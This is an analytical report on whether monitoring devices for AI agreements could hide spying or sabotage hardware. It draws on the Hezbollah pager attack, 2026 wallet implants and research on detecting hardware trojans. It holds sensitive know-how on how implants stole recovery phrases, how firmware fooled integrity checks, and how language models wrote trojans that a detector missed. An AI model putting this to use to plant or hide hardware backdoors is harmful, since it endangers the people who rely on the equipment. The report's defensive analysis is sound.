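Fighters would wear the radios mainly in battle, so Mossad also wanted a device that people carried all the time. Hezbollah preferred pagers to mobile phones, which Israel could track, and already bought pagers from Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese company. Reuters' *How Hezbollah was fooled into purchasing explosive pagers* reports that Gold Apollo's chairman, Hsu Ching-kuang, said a former employee and her boss, whom he knew only as Tom, had approached him about three years earlier. He gave them a licence to design their own products and sell them under his company's name. Hsu was unimpressed by their pager, the AR-924, but put it on his website. After the attack he said the devices were "entirely different" from his own designs, according to MPR News' *Tracking the exploding pagers used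 in apparent Israeli attack on Hezbollah* (2024).

On paper, the licence belonged to BAC Consulting, a company in Budapest. DW cites a Hungarian report that a second company, Norta Global in Sofia, was really behind the deal and supplied the pagers. Hungarian and Bulgarian authorities said they had no record of either firm making or shipping the pagers. The retired agents told CBS News that Mossad had made them itself.

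Mossad also needed a seller Hezbollah trusted, so it used a saleswoman who had dealt with the group before and, by most accounts, did not know she was working for Mossad. She recommended the AR-924 for its long battery life. The agents said she offered the first batch free, but a person familiar with Hezbollah's inquiry told Reuters that the seller kept cutting the price until the buyer agreed. When other customers asked for the pager, Mossad quoted them a high price to deter them.

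The AR-924 was so new that a careful buyer would have found no trace of it, so someone created online shops, advertisements and forum posts about it. A former Israeli intelligence officer explained the reasoning to Reuters: "You want to make sure that if they look, they find something." Some of this material would have failed a closer check. One website named a Hong Kong distributor that did not appear in the territory's company records.

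The Jerusalem Post interviewed a retired officer who uses the name Adam Feyn and has written a partly fictionalised book about the operation. He said that Hezbollah distrusted any product a seller pitched to it, and that some of its officials opposed the purchase. But its old pagers were wearing out and the model was no longer on sale, so it needed a different one.

Mossad's chief, David Barnea, said that the first 500 pagers reached Lebanon weeks before 7 October 2023, according to Ynetnews' *Mossad head speaks for first time about Hezbollah pager operation*. Hezbollah began handing out a much larger batch in February 2024, and estimates of the number in use that September are close to 5,000. *Survivors of Israel's pager attack on Hezbollah last year struggle to recover* (Mroue and El Deeb, 2025) reports a lower figure from a Hezbollah official, who said the group had ordered 15,000 pagers,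 received 8,000 and distributed nearly half of those. Most of the pagers had therefore worked normally for up to seven months, and some of the radios for up to nine years.

### What Hezbollah checked

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Hezbollah checked the pagers for explosives when they arrived in February by putting them through airport security scanners, which found nothing suspicious. Israeli officials told The Washington Post they believed Hezbollah had also taken some pagers apart and might have X-rayed them. They said the explosive was so well hidden that even someone who dismantled a pager would be very unlikely to notice it.

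Another reason, according to Feyn, is that Hezbollah's technicians were mainly worried about eavesdropping. The retired agents said the pagers could not listen to or track anyone, so a search for a bug would have correctly found none. The American technician who examined typewriters in Moscow in 1978 made a similar mistake.

Some warning signs were noticeable without special equipment. The seller's website advertised 85 days of use on one charge, but Hezbollah noticed that the batteries ran down faster than expected. Some members complained that the pagers were bulky or got hot. The group's inquiry later blamed negligence and cleared its officials of working with Israel, according to the official who spoke to Mroue and El Deeb.

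Israel also acted against the people checking the devices. Yoav Gallant, the defence minister at the time, described this in an interview that Israel's military censor did not clear for publication until September 2026. He says in Ynetnews' *New details reveal how Israel protected Hezbollah pager operation after suspicions emerged* (2026) that Israel killed a Hezbollah member who suspected the pagers, then destroyed testing equipment sent to Lebanon, hitting other targets at the same time to disguise the reason. Gallant dates the suspicions to early August 2024. According to a New York Times investigation, summarised in The Times of Israel's *NYT account reveals why Israel feared Hezbollah pager operation was compromised*, Israel killed a technician who suspected the radios. These could be two different men or differing accounts of the same killing.

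Feyn's book adds that Hezbollah wrote to Gold Apollo to follow up on the dead man's last message to the company, and that Mossad intercepted the letter. If this is true, Hezbollah was right to ask the company but had no secure way to get an answer.

In September, Israel learned that Hezbollah had sent three pagers to Iran for examination. According to Ynetnews' *Iran was set to scan Hezbollah pagers*, Netanyahu said he was told the scan would take a day. He brought the operation forward from October. Mossad officers told The Jerusalem Post that the pagers had been at risk of discovery many times before, and that the government's decision to shift its attention from Gaza to Lebanon was also a major reason for the timing.

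### Two days of explosions

At about 3:30 p.m. on 17 September, the pagers beeped and displayed a message. According to The Washington Post, users had to press two buttons to read it, which meant holding the pager in both hands. Less than a minute later, Mossad set off the remaining pagers remotely. Survivors told Mroue and El Deeb that the pagers exploded when people picked them up, whether or not they pressed a button.

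The radios exploded the next day, some of them at funerals for people killed by the pagers. Gallant said the radios had been the main operation, because there were several times as many of them and they were more powerful. But most were still in warehouses, so they did much less harm than Israel had planned.

Casualty figures vary, partly because some people died later and some reports used early counts. CBS News gives the lowest total, and The New Arab gives later figures from Lebanon's health ministry. *How Israel assassinated the Hezbollah operative who uncovered the pager plot* (Cregor, 2026) gives the highest total, which it attributes to reporting cited by Israeli media.

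| Source | Pagers, 17 September | Radios, 18 September | Both days |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News | Not given | Not given | About 30 killed, about 3,000 injured |
| Reuters | Not given | Not given | 39 killed, over 3,400 wounded |
| Mroue and El Deeb | 12 killed, over 3,000 wounded | At least 25 killed, over 600 injured | Not given |
| The New Arab | 12 killed, over 2,750 injured | 30 killed, over 750 wounded | At least 42 killed, over 3,500 wounded |
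| Cregor | Not given | Not given | At least 59 killed, about 4,500 injured |

The ministry's total of 42 deaths is probably the safest to use, because the ministry also gives a count for each day. The higher figure may include people who died of their wounds later, but Cregor gives no breakdown.

The number of civilian casualties is harder to establish. L'Orient Today reported that the 12 people killed on the first day included eight whom Hezbollah announced as members, two children and two health workers. Hezbollah has acknowledged that most of the dead and wounded were its fighters or personnel, but its personnel include hospital staff and administrators. Lebanon's labour minister, a member of Hezbollah, claimed that the attack had killed or injured 4,000 civilians. That figure would include nearly everyone hurt, which is hard to reconcile with the group's statement.

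### No clean pager to compare

The four questions asked of earlier cases have these answers:

| Question | Pagers | Radios |
|---|---|---|
| How did the payload get in? | Mossad made the pagers and sold them through front companies | Mossad rigged the radios before selling them through front companies |
| How did it escape inspection? | Scanners missed it, and technicians were looking mainly for bugs | Unclear, though one technician may have suspected it |
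| What triggered it? | A remote signal, or pressing buttons to read a message | A remote signal |
| What could it reach? | The person carrying the pager and anyone close by | The same, but most radios were in storage |

The NSA had clean Selectrics to compare with the bugged ones, but Hezbollah had no clean AR-924 because Mossad created the model for the attack. RANE, a risk consultancy, cites a report that one of the front companies also made ordinary pagers for other customers. Those pagers might have helped an investigator who knew about them, but they would not have shown what an AR-924 was supposed to contain.

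Rigging the whole product line also made the operation fragile. If every unit contains a payload, the sampling odds worked out earlier no longer matter. A single teardown is enough if the laboratory can recognise the payload, which is why three pagers on their way to Iran could threaten an operation involving thousands. More teardowns don't help a laboratory that can't recognise it, so Hezbollah needed a better laboratory, or a trustworthy description of every part, much more than a larger sample.

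A performance test would not have revealed the sabotage to Hezbollah, because the pagers worked, and the radio receiver they needed for messages could also receive the command to explode.

### Were the pagers illegal booby-traps?

Israel is a party to Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts mines, booby-traps and similar weapons in armed conflict. The protocol defines a booby-trap as a device that kills or injures unexpectedly when someone disturbs an apparently harmless object or does something apparently safe. A separate category, "other devices", covers munitions placed by hand and set off manually, by remote control or with a timer.

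Article 7(2) bans both kinds of weapon when they take the form of "apparently harmless portable objects" specifically designed and constructed to contain explosives. On a plain reading, a pager that Mossad built to explode closely fits this description. UN human rights experts cited the rules on booby-traps when they condemned the attack as a possible war crime.

Defenders of the attack can argue that the pagers fall outside both definitions, because Israel set many of them off remotely and nobody put them in place by hand. This argument is rather technical and doesn't work well for the pagers that exploded when someone pressed a button to read a message. Defenders can also argue that a working pager with an explosive inside is an adapted object, not one specifically constructed as a bomb. The Pentagon's law of war manual supports this narrow reading. It says the ban is meant to prevent mass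 production of dangerous objects that might attract civilians, especially children, and does not prohibit adapting other objects as booby-traps.

The retired agents' account weakens the second argument, since they said Mossad manufactured the pagers from the start. The radios may be a less clear case. They looked like a model that the Japanese company Icom had stopped making in 2014, but Icom said it was highly unlikely to have made them.

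Even a permitted weapon must be aimed at lawful targets, and the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Israeli security officials say they sold the pagers only to Hezbollah and tested them to make sure they would hurt only the person holding one. An analysis published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, concluded that the attack may have been lawful if Israeli officials believed in good faith that most of those affected were legitimate targets.

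Critics reply that Hezbollah runs hospitals and holds seats in parliament, so carrying its pager did not make someone a fighter. Israel also could not see who was holding each pager when it sent the signal. A preacher who lost his sight told Mroue and El Deeb that his young daughters used to play with his pager. The protocol restricts these weapons in towns where ground forces are not fighting, unless they are placed on or near a military target or the attacker takes steps to protect civilians, such as issuing a warning. Israel could hardly have issued one without revealing the plot.

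The case that the pagers violated Article 7(2) looks strong. Whether the attack was also indiscriminate depends on what Israel knew about the people carrying them, which it has not made public. No court has ruled on either question. Thirteen Lebanese sued Gold Apollo in Taiwan, but the court dismissed the case in early 2026 because their documents did not comply with Taiwanese law.

The protocol gives the host of a monitoring device limited protection. It regulates weapons used in armed conflict, so it may not clearly cover a bomb that a state hides in a sensor during peacetime and never sets off. A monitoring agreement would need its own ban on hidden explosives and a way for the host to check for them.

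### What buyers changed afterwards

Organisations that thought they might be targeted next reacted the fastest. Within days, Iran's Revolutionary Guards stopped using all communication devices and began inspecting them. Lebanon banned pagers and radios on flights from Beirut. Hezbollah warned Turkey about another shipment, and Turkish officials seized it.

Procurement rules from 2025 and 2026 that exist because of the pagers are harder to find. RANE notes that the US Commerce Department proposed banning certain Chinese and Russian parts in internet-connected cars on 23 September 2024, six days after the pagers exploded. The department adopted the rule in January 2025, but its concerns were data collection and remote shutdown. Since April 2025, India has required makers of internet-connected security cameras to submit hardware and source code to approved laboratories. It published those requirements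 before the attack, mainly out of concern about spying. The FCC's bans on foreign drones, routers and inverters were also far too broad to be explained by the pagers.

Most of these rules would not have stopped the pagers, because Hezbollah thought it was buying a Taiwanese brand from companies in the European Union. A ban on an enemy's products doesn't work if the buyer doesn't know the enemy made them. Checking the seller's company registration, or asking the brand's real owner for the design through a secure channel, would have been more useful. RANE also doubts that governments could inspect more than a small share of imported goods, even if they moved production to friendlier countries.

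A small number of monitoring devices is much easier to inspect than a country's imports, so a host could examine a thousand power meters far more thoroughly than any customs service examines phones.

### How far the comparison with treaty devices goes

A host has some reason to see the pagers as a warning. Hezbollah gave thousands of people a sealed device for its most sensitive operations and stopped thinking about it because it worked. A monitoring device that ran without trouble for two years would probably come to seem just as ordinary. If the monitor alone designed the devices, it could also rig every unit, as Mossad did, and leave the host without a clean one.

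Hezbollah had fewer ways to check its pagers than a treaty host would have, because it was buying secretly. It could not send engineers to watch the pagers being assembled, as a host could insist on doing, and it could not even write to the manufacturer without Israel reading the letter. A monitor would also find it harder to stop inspections the way Israel tried to. Israel was already exchanging fire with Hezbollah, whereas a monitor that bombed a host's laboratory to stop it testing a power meter would start a war.

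The devices would also do different kinds of harm. The pagers injured so many people because their owners carried them and held them up to read. A sensor bolted to a rack would mostly endanger equipment, along with any technician nearby. But a small explosion or fire beside expensive servers could do far more financial damage than a pager exploding in someone's pocket. The host also could not assume that the data center would be empty.

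A clamp-on meter can work without receiving messages, so the host could ban receivers in it. This would remove the easiest way to trigger thousands of devices at once, but the meter could still contain a timer or a trigger like Stuxnet's.

The pagers also show that investigating a suspicious device can be dangerous. Israel attacked early because Hezbollah was about to discover the sabotage. If a host sent a suspicious installed sensor away for tests, a monitor that learned of it might trigger any sabotage in the others while it still could. The host would be safer doing its most thorough examinations before installation. If it became suspicious later, it would want to isolate all devices of that type before letting the monitor know.

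### What a saboteur would lose

A hidden bomb works only once. As one of the retired agents told CBS News, "We can't use the pagers again because we already did that." If Hezbollah had discovered the devices before the attack, Israel would have lost almost as much, without any of the benefit. Feyn describes a 2019 debate in which senior Mossad officers opposed the pager plan because they feared that if Hezbollah found a rigged pager, it might also look for the rigged radios, which had taken Mossad half a decade to get into place.

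If a monitor were caught with a payload in one treaty device, the host would have good reason to remove every device the monitor had supplied. The monitor would then no longer know what was happening in the data centers it most wanted to watch. If the agreement was reciprocal, the host would probably also withdraw from its own limits on AI. Other countries would start taking apart equipment from the same supplier, including equipment with no connection to AI.

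The monitor would also have difficulty denying responsibility. Mossad hid behind companies in Budapest and Sofia, but a treaty device would arrive with an inventory, seals and a record of who had handled it. This record could protect an honest monitor if a third country had altered the device on the way. Without such a record, a third country could perhaps wreck the agreement by hiding an implant in the device for the host to find.

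These losses should deter a monitor that expects the agreement to last, but they would matter much less to one about to go to war. RANE argues that an attack like Israel's probably makes sense only at the start of a war or during one, and would be less effective against a large state with more resilient communications. It also cites a report that the CIA decided against a similar operation because of the risk to innocent people. Few intelligence services could carry out such an attack, and fewer would be willing to, but some of the states most likely to sign an agreement on AI could.

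## How well hidden hardware can be found, 2018 to 2026

Israeli officials believed that Hezbollah took some of its pagers apart and still missed the explosives. Thieves used far cruder implants against owners of Ledger cryptocurrency wallets, and anyone who opened the case could see an extra circuit board. But most owners had no reason to open the case until the thieves began emptying their accounts in October 2026.

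### An extra board behind the screen

A hardware wallet is a small device that keeps the secret keys to someone's cryptocurrency off their computer. When the owner sets it up, its screen shows a recovery phrase of 24 words. Anyone who has those words can rebuild the wallet on another device and spend the money.

Joe Grand, a well-known hardware hacker, took apart an early version of the implant from a wallet called the Nano X. His slides, *Reverse Engineering a Ledger Nano X Hardware Implant* (2026), show how it worked:

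1. A tiny processor on the added board tapped the wires between the wallet's security chip and its screen.
2. It compared the signals on those wires with stored patterns for the letters a to z, which took up only about 320 bytes.
3. It passed the words to a cellular modem with its own built-in SIM and a hand-wound antenna.
4. The modem sent the words out over the mobile phone network.

Ledger found implants that did the same thing in wallets from CryptoBilis, an authorised reseller based in Malaysia, according to *Ledger says hardware implant in cryptocurrency wallets stole recovery phrases* (Martin, 2026). The thieves collected phrases quietly and drained the accounts on 9 October. *Who Is Planting Backdoors in Ledger Crypto Wallets?* (Zetter, 2026) reports that the research company Bitquery traced about $102 million from roughly 315 accounts. A week later Bitquery raised the number of accounts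 to 335. Ledger has verified neither figure, according to Onchain Diary's *The Ledger Supply-Chain Hack*.

Ledger's authenticity test, Genuine Check, confirms that a wallet contains a real Ledger security chip. The tampered wallets passed because the thieves had left that chip untouched and read its output on the way to the screen. A monitor's digital signature on a sensor reading would have the same limitation for a host. It could prove that the right chip produced the reading, but not that the box contained no hidden hardware.

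The packaging didn't reveal the tampering either. Mark Karpelès, the former head of the failed cryptocurrency exchange Mt. Gox, said his tampered wallet arrived in intact shrink wrap. Zorz's *Hidden implant in Ledger hardware wallets linked to $93M theft* (2026) reports his view that opening the device is the only reliable way to find the extra board, which sat where the screen's padding should be.

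Grand found other traces inside the Nano X. The thieves had fitted a smaller battery to make room for the implant and altered the battery gauge so that it always showed a full charge. Hezbollah had noticed its pagers' batteries running down too quickly, and a false gauge makes such a fault easier to miss. A host could still detect the fast drain by timing how long a device runs instead of reading its display.

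### Warnings in March, thefts in October

Grand told Ledger about the implants in March 2026, seven months before the thefts. He had found them in four wallets from unauthorised online sellers who tended to vanish after a few weeks. These finds seemed to confirm Ledger's long-standing advice to buy from its own website or an authorised reseller, but the implants later turned up at CryptoBilis, an authorised reseller.

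Nobody has publicly established where the thieves got the wallets. Ledger says the tampering happened after the devices left its control. It has suggested that resellers bought stock from unofficial sources or resold returned wallets that someone had altered. The second would need no accomplice, since a thief could buy a wallet, add the board, rewrap it and return it for a refund.

A German customer using the name Johannes disputes this. He told Zetter that he had found implants in two wallets from different branches of MediaMarkt, an electronics chain, and that an employee said returns go back to Ledger. Ledger replied in October that it had not examined his wallets and that checks of German stock had found no tampering. By 30 November, Ledger had confirmed modified devices outside Southeast Asia and was still investigating in Germany and the United Arab Emirates, according to EconoTimes'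 *Trezor Identifies Implants in Three Safe 5 Devices* (2026). A problem at one Malaysian shop is therefore unlikely to explain all the cases, but this doesn't show that anyone tampered with wallets at the factory.

CryptoBilis was also sold in 2026, and a co-founder said the founders gave up their access in March. No public evidence connects the sale with the implants, and the culprits remain unidentified.

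The wallets show how long even a crude implant can go undetected when everyone relies on seals, sellers and an electronic certificate. They are a poor guide to how well a state could hide something, because the criminals who made these implants, apparently in fair numbers, only had to fool people who would never look inside. The Soviet engineers who hid electronics in a typewriter's metal bar expected professional inspectors.

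### Five ways to look

An inspector can examine a device as a whole, then its circuit boards, then the signals it gives off, and finally the inside of its chips. Deeper examination generally costs more, and the last step destroys the unit. The costs below are order-of-magnitude estimates for equipment and exclude staff.

| Method | What it can find | What it misses | Equipment cost | Does the unit survive? |
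|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing | Added material | Swapped chips, altered software, additions offset by removals | Hundreds of dollars | Yes |
| X-raying the whole device | Extra boards, chips and antennas | Some explosives, altered software | Tens of thousands of dollars or more | Usually |
| Comparing circuit boards | Added parts and wiring | Look-alike chips, changes inside chips | Hundreds to thousands of dollars | Usually |
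| Measuring power and radio signals | Implants active during the test | Dormant or very small implants | Thousands of dollars or more | Yes |
| Imaging chips in layers | Altered circuits | Backdoors in the approved design, altered software | Hundreds of thousands of dollars or more | No |

### Weighing and X-raying the whole device

Weighing can reveal hidden hardware only if untampered units weigh nearly the same. Suppose untampered power meters weigh 200 grams on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 grams. Reuters reported that each rigged pager held about six grams of explosive. Six extra grams in a meter would be 20 standard deviations, which a decent scale would detect, but an added chip weighing 0.05 grams would be too light to distinguish from ordinary variation.

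A saboteur can also remove something to compensate for the added weight. The smaller battery in Grand's Nano X probably offset some of the implant's weight, even if it was meant to save space. A host also needs the weight of an unaltered unit for comparison, and Hezbollah had no such unit.

X-rays show metal well because dense materials absorb more of the beam. An extra circuit board or a coil of antenna wire should stand out if the inspector knows what the normal interior looks like. The American technicians who found the typewriter implants compared their X-rays with a known standard. Plastic explosive is much harder to detect because it consists mostly of light elements, as ordinary plastics do, and a thin sheet pressed between battery cells looks like part of the battery. Airport scanners missed the explosive in the pagers.

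A CT scanner combines X-rays from many angles into a three-dimensional picture, so one part no longer hides another. This would help with a crowded device, but an explosive would still look similar to plastic. A host worried about explosives would do better to cut open some batteries and test the contents chemically, which would destroy those units.

### Comparing circuit boards with a reference

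Grand advises wallet owners to open the case and compare the inside with pictures of a known good device. This is enough for the Nano X because the wallet has few parts and the added board is large by comparison.

Smaller additions are possible without a state's budget. In 2019 the security researcher Monta Elkins used about $200 of equipment to solder a chip about five millimetres across onto the motherboard of a Cisco firewall. When the firewall started up, the chip changed the firewall's settings and gave him control. An inspector with a good photograph of an untouched board would have a fair chance of spotting the chip. Without the photograph, the inspector would have to decide whether one small black component among hundreds belonged there.

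Boards that nobody has tampered with also differ from each other, because manufacturers change suppliers for ordinary parts and revise layouts between batches. Each change will look suspicious to someone comparing photographs. A treaty could reduce these false alarms by requiring all the meters to come from one production run with one list of parts.

Ledger's newer Nano Gen5 has a sealed one-piece body, which makes tampering easier to notice from outside but presumably makes the inside harder to check. That may be a sensible trade for someone buying one wallet, but a host with a thousand meters would probably prefer a case held together with screws.

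### Measuring power use and radio signals

An implant needs electricity, and its circuits give off faint radio waves as they switch. Inspectors can use these effects to test a chip without opening it. They first record the power use or emissions of several chips performing a fixed task. Then they destroy those chips to confirm that they were clean. The recordings become a fingerprint, and the inspectors compare every other chip with it.

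Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues proposed this method in *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting* (2007). In their simulations, it could find malicious circuits 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the chip's main circuit. It would suit a treaty well because a host that tears down a random sample of meters could use that sample to create the fingerprint for the rest.

Detection is harder on real hardware because no two chips are exactly alike, even from the same factory. In *Hardware Trojan Detection by Delay and Electromagnetic Measurements* (2015), Ngo, Exurville and colleagues took this variation into account when they tested a set of programmable chips. They had a better than 95% chance of detecting an added circuit larger than 1.7% of the original. On a chip with 50,000 logic gates, that is 850 gates, but a saboteur might need only a few dozen to recognise a trigger and switch something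 off.

The test also has to activate the implant, or at least make part of it switch. The Ledger implant searched for a recovery phrase, so an inspector sweeping for radio signals would have needed to set up the wallet with a throwaway phrase during the sweep. Even that might not work in a shielded laboratory, because a cellular modem normally searches for a phone mast before it transmits and the shielding blocks all outside signals. The inspector would have to provide a small test mast as well. Grand lists something similar among his next steps.

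A payload set to activate on a certain date might also give off no signal during the test, and an explosive with no circuit of its own would never give one off.

### Imaging a chip layer by layer

The most direct way to check a chip is to take it apart and compare it with its design. Puschner, Moos and colleagues tried this in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), the most useful public experiment on the question. They used four chips from successive manufacturing generations (90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres), where a smaller number means finer circuits.

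One group of researchers, the red team, made 40 small changes. They already had the finished chips, so they altered the design files instead, which produces the same kind of mismatch. The other group, the blue team, didn't know what the changes were or where to find them. It worked as follows:

1. Remove the chip's packaging and upper layers, using chemicals and polishing.
2. Take thousands of pictures of the lowest layers with a scanning electron microscope.
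3. Line the pictures up with the design file.
4. Use software to compare each standard cell (a small ready-made block of circuitry) with the cell that the design has in that position.

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, or 92.5%. All three it missed were on the 28-nanometre chip, not the three older ones. There were also about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, or one in 3,000. Roughly 93% of the alarms were therefore false, though a person can usually dismiss a false alarm by looking at the picture. Dirt caused some of them, since a speck of dust or a hair could cover a whole row of cells on the smallest chip. The researchers expected cleaner preparation to help.

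These results are encouraging for a host, but they have some important limits. The blue team had the complete design files, which a company that sells commercial processors is unlikely to hand over. It also assumed that the original design was free of sabotage. A harder version of the task is to check a scanned layout against the code, written in a hardware design language, from which engineers generate the layout. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem.

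Some changes barely alter the shapes in the picture. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2013), in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, showed how a saboteur could change only the doping, the traces of other elements that determine how each part of a transistor conducts. Their example weakened a random number generator without changing its wiring. A year later, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues showed in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* that an electron microscope could reveal such changes, but this takes extra preparation and many more measurements, so a laboratory would find them only if it looked for them specifically.

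X-ray imaging at large research facilities may eventually reduce the need to strip chips. A Swiss-led team reached a resolution of about 15 nanometres in 2017 and 4 nanometres in 2024. But these experiments examined tiny pieces cut from chips and needed a particle accelerator to produce the X-rays. For now, a host should expect imaging to destroy the chip. Any conclusion about the rest of the shipment therefore depends on the sampling odds worked out earlier for teardowns.

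### Why simple devices are easier to clear

The number of false alarms grows with the size of the chip. At the blue team's rate, a small microcontroller with 30,000 cells would produce about ten, which one person could check in ten minutes at one minute each. A chip with a billion cells would produce more than 300,000, which would take one person nearly three working years to check at that speed.

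A simple sensor can also use older chips. The blue team missed nothing in chips made at 40 nanometres or above, and such chips are adequate for a processor that reads a current once a minute. A network tap handles far more data and would probably need newer chips, whose circuits are finer than any in the experiment. The host would therefore have weaker evidence that the tap is safe, although it has more to lose from a sabotaged tap than from a sabotaged sensor.

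Having fewer parts also makes hidden hardware easier to find at every other level. A small board has fewer places to hide a component, and an implant accounts for a larger share of the total weight and power use. A competent laboratory could clear a meter with one processor, a sensor and a handful of other parts, but clearing a whole server to the same standard would be a research project that might never be finished.

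### Why firmware needs its own check

Firmware is the software stored permanently in a device, and none of the pictures described above would normally show whether someone had changed it. For example, Grand found that someone had replaced the main processor in two wallets from Trezor, Ledger's main competitor, with one that ran altered code (Zetter, 2026, *Trezor Wallets Also Compromised with Implants*). Trezor publishes its code, which made it easy to modify. The genuine processors had a lock that prevented changes to their code, so the attackers put in unlocked ones.

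An honest wallet chooses its recovery phrase at random from an astronomically large number of possibilities. The altered ones chose from a dozen or so that the attackers already knew. Setting up a wallet once would reveal nothing, since one random-looking phrase is as good as another. But if there are 12 phrases and each is equally likely, someone who sets it up five times has a chance of

1 − (12 × 11 × 10 × 9 × 8) / 12⁵ ≈ 62%

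of getting the same phrase twice. With ten tries the chance is above 99%. On an honest wallet a repeat would practically never happen. A test aimed at a particular kind of cheating can therefore be very cheap, although somebody has to think of the cheat first.

One of the wallets also contained a memory card with a copy of the legitimate firmware. The integrity check examined that copy while the wallet ran the altered firmware. Rashid (2018) had demonstrated a related weakness in the Ledger Nano S. Its security chip checked the main processor's firmware by requesting a copy from that processor, so an altered processor could send back the legitimate code, much like Stuxnet did.

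Reading the memory chip directly avoids the trick, but the host would have to insist on memory it can read. Many manufacturers lock their processors to keep out competitors and thieves, and the host could confirm very little about a locked processor without breaking in. Grand was able to extract the implant's code partly because its makers had not locked it.

Trezor's public statements lagged behind these finds. Grand reported the first wallet in August 2026, but on 13 October a Trezor executive said there was "not a single piece of evidence" of compromised devices. Those two wallets came from unauthorised sellers, as Ledger's first ones had. Markovic (2026) reports in *Trezor warns some of its wallets may hide a seed-stealing implant* that the company was warning customers by 2 November. It later confirmed implants in wallets sold by CryptoBilis, which were a newer model, the Safe 5. EconoTimes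 counts three such wallets, while Fikar, in *Trezor potvrdil čtyři zařízení s implantátem od CryptoBilis*, counts four.

Trezor says a software update neutralises the implants in the Safe 5, but the update can't protect a phrase that has already leaked. A host that found a spying implant would likewise have to replace the device and every key and password it could have accessed.

### What AI tools have changed so far

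The best evidence that AI helps comes from checking chip designs before manufacture. *TrojanLoC* (2025) used a language model to search design code for malicious changes and reported an F1 score of 0.99 for deciding whether a section of code contained one. F1 combines the share of real changes found with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect. The researchers inserted the changes automatically into a large collection of designs, so the score is weaker evidence that the method would find a backdoor that a patient engineer has disguised as a mistake.

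AI can also help saboteurs. In *Unleashing GHOST* (2024), Faruque, Jamieson and colleagues had language models write malicious circuits and add them to working designs. An existing machine-learning detection program missed every one that the researchers could turn into a working circuit. Both experiments used models much weaker than those of late 2026, and stronger ones could well improve both attack and defence.

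Physical inspection has changed less, as far as public evidence shows. Software already does most of the comparing in chip imaging, and a better program could dismiss many of the false alarms, but it could not recover a row of cells covered by a hair. Grand's slides show a logic analyser, a debugger and a smart-card reader, all tools that electronics laboratories have used for years. Johannes found his first implant by taking the wallet apart at home.

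## Monitoring devices proposed for AI data centers, 2023 to 2026

How thoroughly a host needs to search a device depends on what the device has access to. Researchers have proposed equipment for AI data centers ranging from a seal on a cabinet door to a lock that could stop every chip in the building. Much of it has not been built, so the host's objections can still affect the designs.

### Safeguards against hidden functions

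Baker and colleagues, who warned of espionage and sabotage through monitoring devices, also make the most extensive proposals for addressing these risks. They describe six largely independent ways to check a state's use of AI chips. One uses security features inside the chips, and three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. The other two would put new devices in the host's building, one using network taps and the other using sensors for quantities such as power and temperature.

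Separate devices appeal to the monitor because the monitor has little reason to trust the AI chips. The chips' security features have a poor record, and replacing four million chips with safer ones would cost about $120 billion, at $30,000 each. A sensor can be much simpler than an AI chip, and technicians can add it to chips already in use.

To protect the host, they suggest three kinds of safeguard:

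- Both sides use the same designs, which are open to inspection and as simple as possible. The two sides might also develop them jointly.
- The host watches the manufacturing and assembly, scans the finished devices, and tears down a random sample.
- The host physically limits how much each device can send out, and what.

They admit that these measures would be challenging. They also suggest that inspectors could read a sensor's records on site, with the host's staff watching, so the sensor would need no line out of the building.

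The number of devices could be a problem. One sensor per rack might be enough if the monitor can tolerate a large margin of error, but a small margin might require a sensor or tap for every AI chip, which would mean millions of devices worldwide. More precise sensors also have to go deeper into the host's equipment. A few standard electricity meters can measure a whole data center, but measuring one chip precisely may require redesigning the server to fit a part between the chip and its power supply, where it could cut the power.

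### How other proposals treat the danger

Most of the other work focuses on catching a dishonest host. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) describe ten methods, from satellite images to inspections of chip factories, few of which involve installing anything in a data center. In their summary of limitations, they note that inspections may seem intrusive and raise concerns about privacy and sovereignty, but they do not mention sabotage.

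*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, considers backdoors, including in a secure processor that would sit beside each AI chip and confirm its location. They warn that someone could extract the processor's private key and use it to make another computer impersonate the chip. This would deceive the monitor without damaging the host's building.

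Article VII of the 2025 draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists its monitoring methods, which include tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. According to the commentary on the article, monitoring should reveal no more than it has to, so that military secrets and users' data stay private. Neither the article nor its commentary discusses whether the equipment might damage the facility.

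One provision of the draft could make that danger worse. At facilities that matter most to national security, it would allow more automated monitoring and give foreign inspectors less access. This suits a host that fears spies on its premises, but one that fears sabotaged equipment would probably want more escorted inspectors and fewer devices.

In 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten compared proposals only on technical feasibility, leaving out legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions, which would include most of a host's objections. Cankaya and colleagues, also writing in 2026, took malicious hardware much more seriously. They designed their network device so that the two sides never have to trust the same processor, because such shared trust is difficult to establish. They add that transparent designs and supply chains could help to establish it. Their design protects information, but a saboteur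 may only want to turn equipment off.

### What each device could do

The table ranks six devices by how much harm each could do through its normal connections if it were sabotaged. The ranking is an inference from how each device works, not a finding from any of these papers.

| Device | What it touches | Power and data link | Worst a sabotaged one could do through its connections |
|---|---|---|---|
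| Seal | A door, cabinet or case | Neither, in its simplest form | Almost nothing |
| Camera | Its mounting, though it sees the room | Power, and a link unless inspectors collect the recordings | Film screens, keyboards and the layout |
| Clip-on power sensor | The outside of a power cable | A little power, and a link unless inspectors read it on site | Reveal what the chips are doing |
| Passive network tap | The light in a data cable | None for the splitter, both for the recorder | Copy the host's data |
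| In-line network device | All the traffic on a line | Both | Steal, alter or stop the traffic |
| Disabling lock | The chips' ability to run | Power, and a way to receive commands or permission | Stop or destroy the chips |

The risk of explosives or fire doesn't follow this order, because it depends on the space inside a device's casing, not its connections. A camera housing has room for far more explosive than the few grams in each of the Lebanon pagers, while a seal made of wire and a small metal cap has hardly any room. A host worried mainly about explosives would therefore examine the cameras before the taps.

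**Seals and cameras.** An electronic seal needs a battery and perhaps a radio, so a host would have reason to prefer a seal without electronics. A camera records whatever is in front of it, including a password as someone types it. The two sides can agree on a fixed field of view, as the parties to START did, and keep screens out of it.

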